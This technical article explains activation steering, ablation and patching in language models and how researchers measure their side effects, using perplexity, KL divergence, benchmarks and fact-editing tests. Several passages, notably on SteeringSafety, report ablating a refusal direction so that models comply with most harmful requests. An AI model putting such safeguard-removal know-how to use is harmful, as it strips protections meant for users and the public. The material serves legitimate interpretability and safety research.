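# Measuring the off-target effects of steering, ablating and patching a model's internals

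## What do steering, ablation and patching change, and what is an off-target effect?

To predict what comes next in a text, a language model computes intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can change these numbers while it runs. Researchers do this to control the model's behaviour without retraining it, or to learn which internal quantities produce a behaviour. Steering adds a vector to the activations, ablation removes something from them, and patching replaces them with activations from a run on a different text.

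Steering, ablation and patching rarely change only what the researcher intended. Any other change they cause is an off-target effect. For example, making a model more concise can also make it appear less expert (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*). A patch can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. How off-target effects arise depends on how each intervention changes the numbers inside the model.

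### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, each activation has 3,072 entries.

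Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately with a large set of simple units, its neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, as the equations in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) make explicit:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

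This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, the vector stays in the sum and every later layer can read it, unless one of them cancels it. This makes an intervention's effects far-reaching and hard to confine.

### What each intervention does to the numbers

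Steering has the simplest formula:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. The vector is usually a difference of means, the model's average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus its average on examples that do not. Versions differ in how much data they use and where they add the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition as computing the vector from a single pair of prompts and adding it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. Neither method changes the model's weights, so steering takes far less compute than fine-tuning.

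A difference of means contains every average difference between the two groups of examples, including unintended ones. If the polite examples are also longer, the "politeness" vector will partly be a length vector. The formula also adds the same αv to every activation, whether or not it already points that way. α has no natural unit. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, scaled the added vector to a third of the activation's length because, in trials, that much influenced the output without making it incoherent.

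Ablation comes in several forms. The crudest replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to the network. Directional ablation removes a single direction and leaves the rest of the activation in place:

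h′ = h − (h·v)v

The vector v must have length 1 so that the dot product h·v gives the size of the activation's component along v. Subtracting that much of v from the activation leaves it with no component along v. The size of the change therefore depends on the input, and an activation that already has no component along v does not change.

Researchers often test a direction by both adding it and ablating it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separates two patterns of response. Adding the direction raised one pattern from 0% to 86% of responses, and ablating it cut that pattern's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length changed nothing.

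A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a finer set of things to remove. It is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large stock. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations, with h again for the activation:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The list f holds one value per feature, most of them zero, and the columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping few features active. To ablate a set of features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts each one's value times its direction:

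h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

The subtraction starts from the original activation h rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the activation. Running the model on ĥ would add the autoencoder's errors to the intended change.

Activation patching needs a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. The experimenter then measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this over layers, positions and components shows where in the model the landmark matters. The replaced part can be the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention head or MLP, or a single neuron.

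What the experiment can find depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about a location, so the patch cannot reveal which components handle the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model stores the language. The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a prompt that elicits the behaviour into one that does not tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary for it.

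Patching a single neuron makes sense only if the network stores the quantity of interest in that neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dropped this assumption with distributed alignment search (DAS). Their toy network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the two hidden neurons contains a mix of both. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives an output of −0.26, which counts as false. A network that stored its first input in that neuron would output true. When the rotation is undone before swapping, every swap gives the predicted answer.

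DAS learns the right rotation instead of assuming it. With R for the rotation and D for a matrix that picks out the dimensions to swap, the new activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_target + D R h_source]

The swap rotates both activations by R, takes the chosen dimensions from the source run and the others from the target run, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's weights frozen, until the outputs after swapping match what the hypothesis predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Because R is trained to produce those outputs, a high score is weaker evidence than the same score from a subspace chosen in advance.

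### Why a change along one direction reaches other features

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, the steering vector is (1, 0), and later layers read another feature along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, 0.6, is also their cosine similarity. Steering with strength 5 adds (5, 0) to the activation, which raises the other feature's reading by 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Every layer that reads that feature now receives 3 extra units, although the steering wasn't meant to change it. In general, adding αv to the activation changes the reading along a direction w by α(v·w), which is zero only when the two directions are perpendicular or the strength α is zero.

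The same geometry affects ablation. Suppose the target feature has the value 2 and the other feature the value 5, so the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Directional ablation removes all 5 units along the first axis, though only 2 came from the target, and the reading along (0.6, 0.8) drops from 6.2 to 3.2. An SAE that had learned both features correctly would subtract only 2 × (1, 0), leaving (3, 4) and a reading of 5, the other feature's true value. This is the best case, since real autoencoders may well have learned the features incorrectly.

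According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out, networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than their activation spaces have dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so representing more features than that causes some interference. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together and nonlinear units can filter out small amounts of noise.

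*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where none is active. Steering plausibly disrupts such an arrangement because it adds a large fixed amount at every token, whether or not the overlapping features are active.

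The counting argument guarantees that some directions overlap, but the overlap it guarantees for any one pair is small. For d directions in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound on the largest absolute cosine similarity as √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). With 3,072 dimensions and ten times as many features, the bound is about 0.017. If two directions had that similarity, adding 5 units along one would change the reading along the other by less than 0.1.

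Larger overlaps seem to come from meaning. Kozlowski and Boutyline built 32 directions from pairs of antonyms, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and steered the model's representation of single words along them. Steering a word along one direction also changed how the model rated it on the other antonym scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. In Llama 3.2 3B, three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the directions' variance, compared with about 9% if they had all been perpendicular. People's ratings of words on such scales show much the same correlations, so some of this off-target effect comes from the concepts themselves and would be hard to remove.

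Overlap is only a first approximation to what steering does. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects measured by Ong and colleagues. The dot product describes the activation at the moment of the edit, but later layers transform the change nonlinearly and can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else.

### Controlling a model and explaining it

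*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes between steering as a way to control a model and steering as a causal test of how internal representations affect behaviour. Ablation and patching can also be used for either purpose. An intervention used for control needs to produce the right output without unwelcome changes elsewhere, while one used for explanation needs to act through the computation that the network uses on ordinary inputs.

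When an intervention is used for control, its efficacy is how far it changes the property it targets, and its specificity is how far it leaves everything else alone. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds, with the main example of steering a model to stop refusing innocent questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tests. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour, which here is refusing truly harmful requests. Robust specificity means it still refuses those requests under changed conditions such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Specificity tends to fall as efficacy rises. For methods with an adjustable steering strength, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports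 that side effects generally grow as the target behaviour gets stronger.

An intervention with poor specificity changes behaviours other than the one it targets. Those changes are collateral damage when they make the model worse at something. The off-target effect that most threatens explanations of the model is a divergent representation, an internal activation outside the range found in ordinary runs. Such an activation can trigger a hidden pathway, which is a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.

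An effect of this kind can be harmless when the goal is to control a model, yet still make an explanation of the model wrong. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a small network in which three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means "class A". Ordinary class A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and class B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to the two class B activations makes both scores positive, so the vector produces the label A every time. But in one of the two cases the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input of either class. A researcher who took that success as evidence of how the network recognises class A would be describing a mechanism it does not use on ordinary inputs.

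In real language models too, steering can succeed without recreating the model's own state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared this with copying in activations from a run already doing the task, at the chosen layer and all later ones. In Qwen, steering achieved 54% of the effect of this copying, and in Llama 82%. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in activations between a run doing the task and one that wasn't. Scaled down to that typical length, they did little, and copying at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of the effect. The researchers picked both settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often successful steering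 fails to recreate the model's own state.

Such an experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than it seems to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show whether the model's own refusals arise there, or whether the intervention would work against new jailbreaks. The first finding may be enough for someone who only wants more refusals on inputs like the tested ones.

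A side effect can also ruin a product without invalidating an experiment. Suppose a patch at one layer turns "Rome" into "Paris" but garbles the sentence that follows. A product built on that patch would be useless, but the experiment concerned only one token, so with the right controls its conclusion about where in the model the landmark matters can still hold.

The same change in behaviour can be the intended result in one study and damage in another. A researcher who ablates a direction to test whether refusal depends on it hopes the model will answer harmful requests. If a company ablates the same direction so that its model will discuss prop knives, answering harmful requests is a safety failure. Grant and colleagues make a parallel point about internal states. If the next weight matrix maps an added vector to zero, the vector cannot affect the matrix's output, so it does not invalidate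 a claim about that output. A claim about what individual weights contribute to the output may still be wrong, because their separate contributions can change while the total stays the same.

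## Which measurements reveal collateral damage?

Researchers look for collateral damage by running a model with and without the intervention on material unrelated to the target. They may compare how well the model predicts ordinary text, which tokens it predicts next, how many exam questions it gets right or how well it writes. These checks often disagree. Much of the evidence for this disagreement comes from fact editing, which replaces one fact with another by changing a model's weights instead of its activations. Editing poses the same measurement problem as steering because everything except the target should stay the same.

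### Perplexity, KL divergence and benchmark accuracy

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Higher perplexity means worse prediction.

Perplexity is easy to measure because it needs only a sample of ordinary text, and it reveals severe damage well. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer, to teach the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this single edit, the model could no longer write coherent text. The researchers then produced edited versions of three models at 23 levels of perplexity each, and found that scores on other tasks fell as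 perplexity rose. They recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to measure ability precisely.

Models with similar perplexity can be damaged to very different degrees. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a cautious setting of LoRA, a fine-tuning method. Perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed at 62.75%. Random noise that raised perplexity to 26.0 cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25%.

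Goyal and Daumé computed perplexity on the steered model's own replies instead of a fixed text. This detects garbled writing, but a model that keeps repeating itself can still have low perplexity, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before the intervention, P, with the distribution after it, P*:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w))

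The KL divergence between the model's original and steered outputs sums over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and steering swaps the last two. The top token stays the same, so a test that compares only top tokens detects no change, but the KL divergence is 0.3 log 3 − 0.1 log 3, or about 0.22. On neutral prompts, where the intervention should change nothing, a value clearly above zero is an off-target effect.

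An intervention can raise KL divergence without doing harm, for example by shifting probability from "big" to "large". Researchers also tend to compute KL divergence at a single position, which misses how small changes build up over a long reply. Its main strength is sensitivity, which also makes it convenient for matching a random control intervention to a real one.

Benchmark accuracy is easier to interpret, but it covers only the abilities that someone has written a test for. Anand's edited Qwen model did as well on MMLU as before, but it was worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones. When each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, its accuracy on facts that had not been edited fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. This test is harsher than ordinary use, where documents don't always conflict.

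A benchmark also can't reveal damage if the model already scores zero before the intervention, because the score can't fall any further. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K's maths problems before any steering, largely because it ignored the formatting instructions.

### Judging what a steered model writes

Steered models usually write free text, so many researchers have another language model grade it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two Gemma models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

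overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Fluent text about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores 0 if it ignores the user's question.

The order of averaging affects the result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders, specifies taking the harmonic mean of each reply's scores, then the ordinary mean over replies. Suppose one reply scores 2, 2 and 0 and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so the method gets 0. Averaging each score across replies first would give 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither reply was good.

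The combined score is a flawed measure of damage. A vector too weak to have any effect gets 0 because the concept is missing, but so does one strong enough to turn the output into gibberish. *Steerable by Design* (2026) avoids this by reporting the concept score separately and measuring the damage from steering with the harmonic mean of only the instruction and fluency scores.

Grading replies one at a time also misses a loss of variety. A model steered towards animals could write fluently about dogs every time. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a diversity score to detect this. A language model lists the examples of the concept across all the steered replies. The score is the normalised entropy of that list, which is high when many examples appear about equally often.

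Any such score depends on the judge. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had people rate 100 outputs from each of four models without knowing how a Llama judge had scored them. The correlation between human and machine ratings of coherence ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 0.94 for Llama 3. The judge's scores also closely matched those of a rule-based grammar checker, but the checker doesn't measure whether a reply is relevant to the prompt.

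### What fact editing revealed

The standard test of specificity in fact editing comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME. Its dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements for researchers to insert into a model. Each comes with neighbourhood prompts, which are about similar subjects and whose answers should stay the same. If the edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, a neighbourhood prompt might be about Montesquieu's native language, which should remain French. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one. The paper took the harmonic mean of this score and two measures of efficacy, much as AxBench later did with its own three scores.

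Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, noticed that the neighbourhood prompts never mention the subject of the edit. After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". So they built a stricter test, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model has to give Montesquieu's mother tongue right after a statement that Danielle Darrieux's is English.

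The table shows their neighbourhood scores for GPT-J. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on the stricter test, presumably because the extra sentence is distracting, so the gap between the edited and unedited models is a better measure of the damage from editing. On the stricter test, that gap grows from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore replaces MEMIT as the method that looks most specific.

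The original score also compares only two tokens, the true answer and the inserted one, so it doesn't measure changes in the probability of other tokens. When the model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, for example, related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence on neighbourhood prompts. For ROME on GPT-J, this divergence was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact.

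Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that the standard neighbourhood score can miss collateral damage. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, which has a setting that limits changes to unrelated facts. As they weakened this setting by a factor of 10,000, the neighbourhood score stayed between 87% and 90%. But the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552, and the share of prompts on which the model's top token matched the unedited model's fell from 95% to 74%.

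Tests that require an exact answer did no better. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the unedited model's answers agreed with the reference answers only a third of the time. Even among those, it almost never produced the expected string, scoring 0.2%, because a model that answers "MIT" fails when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Editing 2,000 other facts raised the score to about 5%. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods, the rankings from the older specificity scores barely correlated between the two datasets (an average rank correlation of 0.10). Rankings by KL divergence and by the overlap of likely tokens before and after editing were much more consistent, averaging 0.82. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) has since adopted both measures.

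Lenient testing inflates efficacy as well. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods had reported success rates of about 96%, but the edited models got only 38.5% of questions right when they had to answer normally. Earlier tests had used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens at each step, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. They had also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. Teacher forcing distorts specificity scores in the same way. On ZsRE questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct got wrong, Liu and colleagues found that it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, because some tokens are easy to guess from earlier ones, for example "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

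Damage can also build up over many edits without the usual checks detecting it. In Anand's experiments, three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though every edit succeeded and the neighbourhood scores looked normal.

Newer methods preserve scores on general benchmarks better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports sharp declines for most earlier methods after 5,000 edits, but scores close to the unedited model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits with its own method. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods that take past edits into account preserve general abilities better, but can still deteriorate after thousands of edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three methods kept scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, largely stable through 30,000 edits. But when Liu and colleagues tested one of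 the three, RLEdit, on the same Llama model, the top token after 2,000 CounterFact edits matched the unedited model's on fewer than 3% of neighbourhood prompts. They made all their edits in one batch instead of one after another, which may explain the difference. Stable benchmark scores are evidence against collapse, but Anand's results show that much else can change while the MMLU score stays the same.

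### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé's distinction between general, control and robust specificity helps to sort these tests. Each is measured as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score.

Perplexity on ordinary text, MMLU and judged fluency test general specificity, because they measure abilities unrelated to the target. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are a control test, because they cover facts close to the edited one. CounterFact+ is close to a robustness test, because it covers the same neighbouring facts in a context that makes mistakes more likely. Robust specificity is separate from the more familiar question of whether steering still works on new kinds of input, though the two are easy to confuse. An intervention can keep its intended effect everywhere and still damage neighbouring behaviour on unusual inputs.

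Steering researchers have mostly tested general specificity, which is the easiest kind to test. Of twelve steering papers and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight checked fluency or benchmark performance, two checked a closely related behaviour, and none checked whether that behaviour survived a change in conditions. So a claim that a steering method has "no side effects" usually rests on tests of general specificity alone. Control tests take more thought because researchers have to decide which related behaviours matter. For a vector that makes a model more polite, a sensible test might be whether the model still corrects a user's mistakes.

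### Comparing methods fairly

A weak intervention does little damage but also has little of its intended effect, so researchers compare methods by varying the steering strength and plotting damage against efficacy. Bhalla and colleagues did this for ten simple topics, including coffee and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts. They counted steering as successful if the output mentioned the topic, and had a judge model rate the output's coherence. The strength settings of different methods aren't comparable, so they measured strength as the length of the change to the activation divided by the activation's original length.

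Success rose with intervention strength and then levelled off, while very strong interventions produced endless repetition. At a well-chosen strength, an SAE feature for yoga led Gemma to write "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree". A steering vector at excessive strength left it repeating the word "initially". With the best methods, which built their directions from the model's output vocabulary, roughly 50–60% of outputs mentioned the topic before coherence fell noticeably below normal. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better trade-off between topic mentions and coherence than any of these methods.

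Results on Gemma-2-2B from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* show that comparing methods at one setting each can be misleading. The table gives changes in judge scores, which range from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate the steering vector, and S-PSR learns a vector whose strength varies from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in instruction score |
|---|---|---|
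| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 |

Difference of means causes the least damage of the three steering methods, but it also has less than half the efficacy of the others, so comparing damage alone is misleading. HyperSteer and S-PSR have almost the same efficacy, so their losses can be compared directly, and S-PSR's is much larger. When no two settings match in efficacy, plotting a full curve of damage against efficacy for each method lets the reader compare two methods at any efficacy both reach.

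The strength also has to be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final scores. Otherwise the choice will partly reflect chance results on those prompts. AxBench used ten instructions per concept, five to choose among 14 strengths and five for the final score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose one strength per method on the full evaluation set and acknowledges that this may make those results somewhat optimistic.

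### Adding up the changes

Suppose steering changes a model's scores on four benchmarks by −6, +6, 0 and 0 points. The average change is zero, which suggests that nothing happened. The root mean square avoids this by squaring each change before averaging:

√((36 + 36 + 0 + 0)/4) = √18 ≈ 4.2 points

The root mean square measures how much the model changed, but not whether it got better or worse, so the largest loss, 6 points, belongs next to it. It also includes noise. Random errors cancel in an ordinary average but not after squaring, so the result will be above zero even if steering does nothing. Running the unsteered model twice with different random seeds gives a baseline for the sampling noise.

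Changes can also cancel out within a single test. In a pilot experiment, Anand measured how strongly a model favored the answer in a false passage over the one it had memorized, before and after 1,000 edits. The average shift was −2.7 on a log-odds scale, but the median was −6.1, because large shifts in the opposite direction offset part of the change in the average. The spread of preferences across facts also fell by more than half, so the model had lost much of its ability to treat facts differently, which an average can't show.

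*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026), a study of models that store facts as a graph, reports the mean damage, the 95th percentile and the maximum. Reporting all three makes sense for language models too, because an intervention that ruins one reply in a hundred may be unacceptable even though its average effect is small.

Combining different kinds of damage also requires weights. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* rescales eleven side-effect measures and averages them with equal weight, counting improvements as negative damage, so a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another. For social bias, it uses the size of the bias score and ignores its sign, so replacing one bias with its opposite doesn't count as an improvement. The ranking of methods varies by measure, so a user who cares mainly about truthfulness will learn more from the truthfulness measure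 than from the average.

### Why "no significant change" is not "no change"

Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 54% chance that at least one will show a significant change even if steering did nothing. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.33%, but this makes real damage harder to detect. That is reasonable when a researcher claims to have found a side effect, but it also makes it easier for a researcher who hopes to find no side effects to report none.

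Failing to find a significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the test may have been too small. In one of Goyal and Daumé's experiments, steering Llama-3.1-8B with a difference of means lowered its MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48% on 500 questions. The drop was not statistically significant, and they concluded that steering largely preserved general abilities, but the best estimate from that experiment is still a loss of 7 points.

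Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest change that would not matter, say 2 points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change must lie between −2 and +2. The Llama result could not pass, because its interval, however wide, includes −7.

Ruling out a 2-point change in accuracy takes a fair amount of data. Suppose steering turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so its accuracy stays the same. If the model answers the same 500 questions with and without steering, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±2.3 points, which is too wide. With 1,000 questions it narrows to ±1.6, which is enough to rule out a 2-point change, even though one answer in ten has switched between right and wrong.

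## How many other behaviours change when one is steered?

Most steering papers have checked only a few behaviours for side effects, but two groups have tested many at once. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards a handful of safety goals and checked each intervention on 18 datasets. Ong and colleagues made steering vectors for 67 behaviours, from empathy to persistence in debugging, and scored how each one changed all 67.

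### Steering for safety goals

Siu and colleagues worked with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The 2026 version of their benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine areas. An earlier version, first titled SteeringControl, used 17.

They steered for five goals. Two concern hallucination, either contradicting a text in the prompt (intrinsic) or inventing unsupported facts (extrinsic). Two concern social bias, either agreeing with toxic statements about a group (explicit) or relying on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions (implicit). The fifth is to remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which makes it less safe. They didn't steer towards more refusal because earlier work had found that strengthening the refusal direction makes models refuse everything.

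Of the five methods they compared, three add a direction to the activations and two ablate one. DIM takes a difference of means and ablates it at every layer. ACE also ablates a difference of means, but at one layer, and then adds back an ordinary amount of it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + (μ·v)v

Here μ is the mean activation on the negative examples, so the component along v ends up at a typical level instead of zero. The three additive methods are Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), PCA and LAT. PCA uses the direction along which the example activations vary most. LAT does the same with differences between random pairs of activations and adds its directions at several layers. The researchers chose each layer and strength on a validation set and rejected any setting that produced an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions.

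They call the size of the off-target effects entanglement. With y for a dataset's score before the intervention and y′ for the score after it, both between 0 and 1, the two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness divides each gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 80% to 84% counts as 20%. The same division would distort side effects, since a fall from 99% to 98% would count as a 100% change. Entanglement is therefore the root mean square of the raw differences.

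Social behaviours changed a great deal under steering. The benchmark tests four undesirable ones: agreeing uncritically with the user, favouring particular brands, posing as a person, and trying to keep the user talking. Average entanglement for these behaviours was above 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models, and in the worst case a score fell by 76 points. Normative judgement, which covers everyday moral dilemmas and political views, was similarly unstable. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average.

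These averages probably understate the side effects of an intervention that works, because they include methods that barely worked, and an intervention that does almost nothing has few side effects. In validation, DIM made Llama comply with 80% of harmful requests and ACE made it comply with 65%, while none of the three additive methods got beyond 7%. Dividing DIM's validation result on Llama by its published ratio of effectiveness to entanglement gives an entanglement of roughly 12 points.

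The stable reasoning scores also provide only limited reassurance. The main reasoning tests required models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single token, so they don't measure reasoning that a model writes out step by step. One of the tests, GPQA, consists of expert-level questions on which small models tend to do little better than guessing, so their scores have little room to fall.

Sample size may explain a little of the gap between social behaviours and reasoning. Each social behaviour has about 110 prompts, while the two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500 questions. Suppose steering changes about one answer in ten and is equally likely to change it in either direction, so the true rate stays the same. The measured rate would typically move by about 3 points with 110 prompts and 1.4 points with 500. This sampling noise could account for a good part of an average change of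 5 points, but not for a fall of 76.

### The same goal can have opposite side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Across the experiments on hallucination, the shifts ranged from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left. (The conference abstract gives 21 and 19.) Steered models often failed to give either permitted answer to the political questions, so *SteeringSafety* compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The results differed greatly from those based on the written answers. A user would notice the invalid answers first, but they are little evidence of a change in political leaning.

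Removing refusal had equally inconsistent effects. Llama endorsed toxic statements much more often and did much worse on moral dilemmas, with morality scores falling by up to 26 points across the benchmark, while Qwen hardly changed on either. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the method and goal are the same.

The choice of method can reverse a side effect too. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but CAA made it worse. The side effects of reducing hallucination therefore depend on the particular vector and how it is applied to the model, not just on the goal.

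An intervention can also have substantial side effects even when it does little to the behaviour it targets. Steering against bias never closed more than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, partly because the models already scored well, but it still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.

The KL limit removed some of the more disruptive settings. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled for the refusal and hallucination goals. For DIM on Gemma, no direction for removing refusal stayed within the limit. But the large changes on Llama came from settings that did, so a next-token comparison on ordinary instructions is a poor check for changes in sycophancy or moral judgement.

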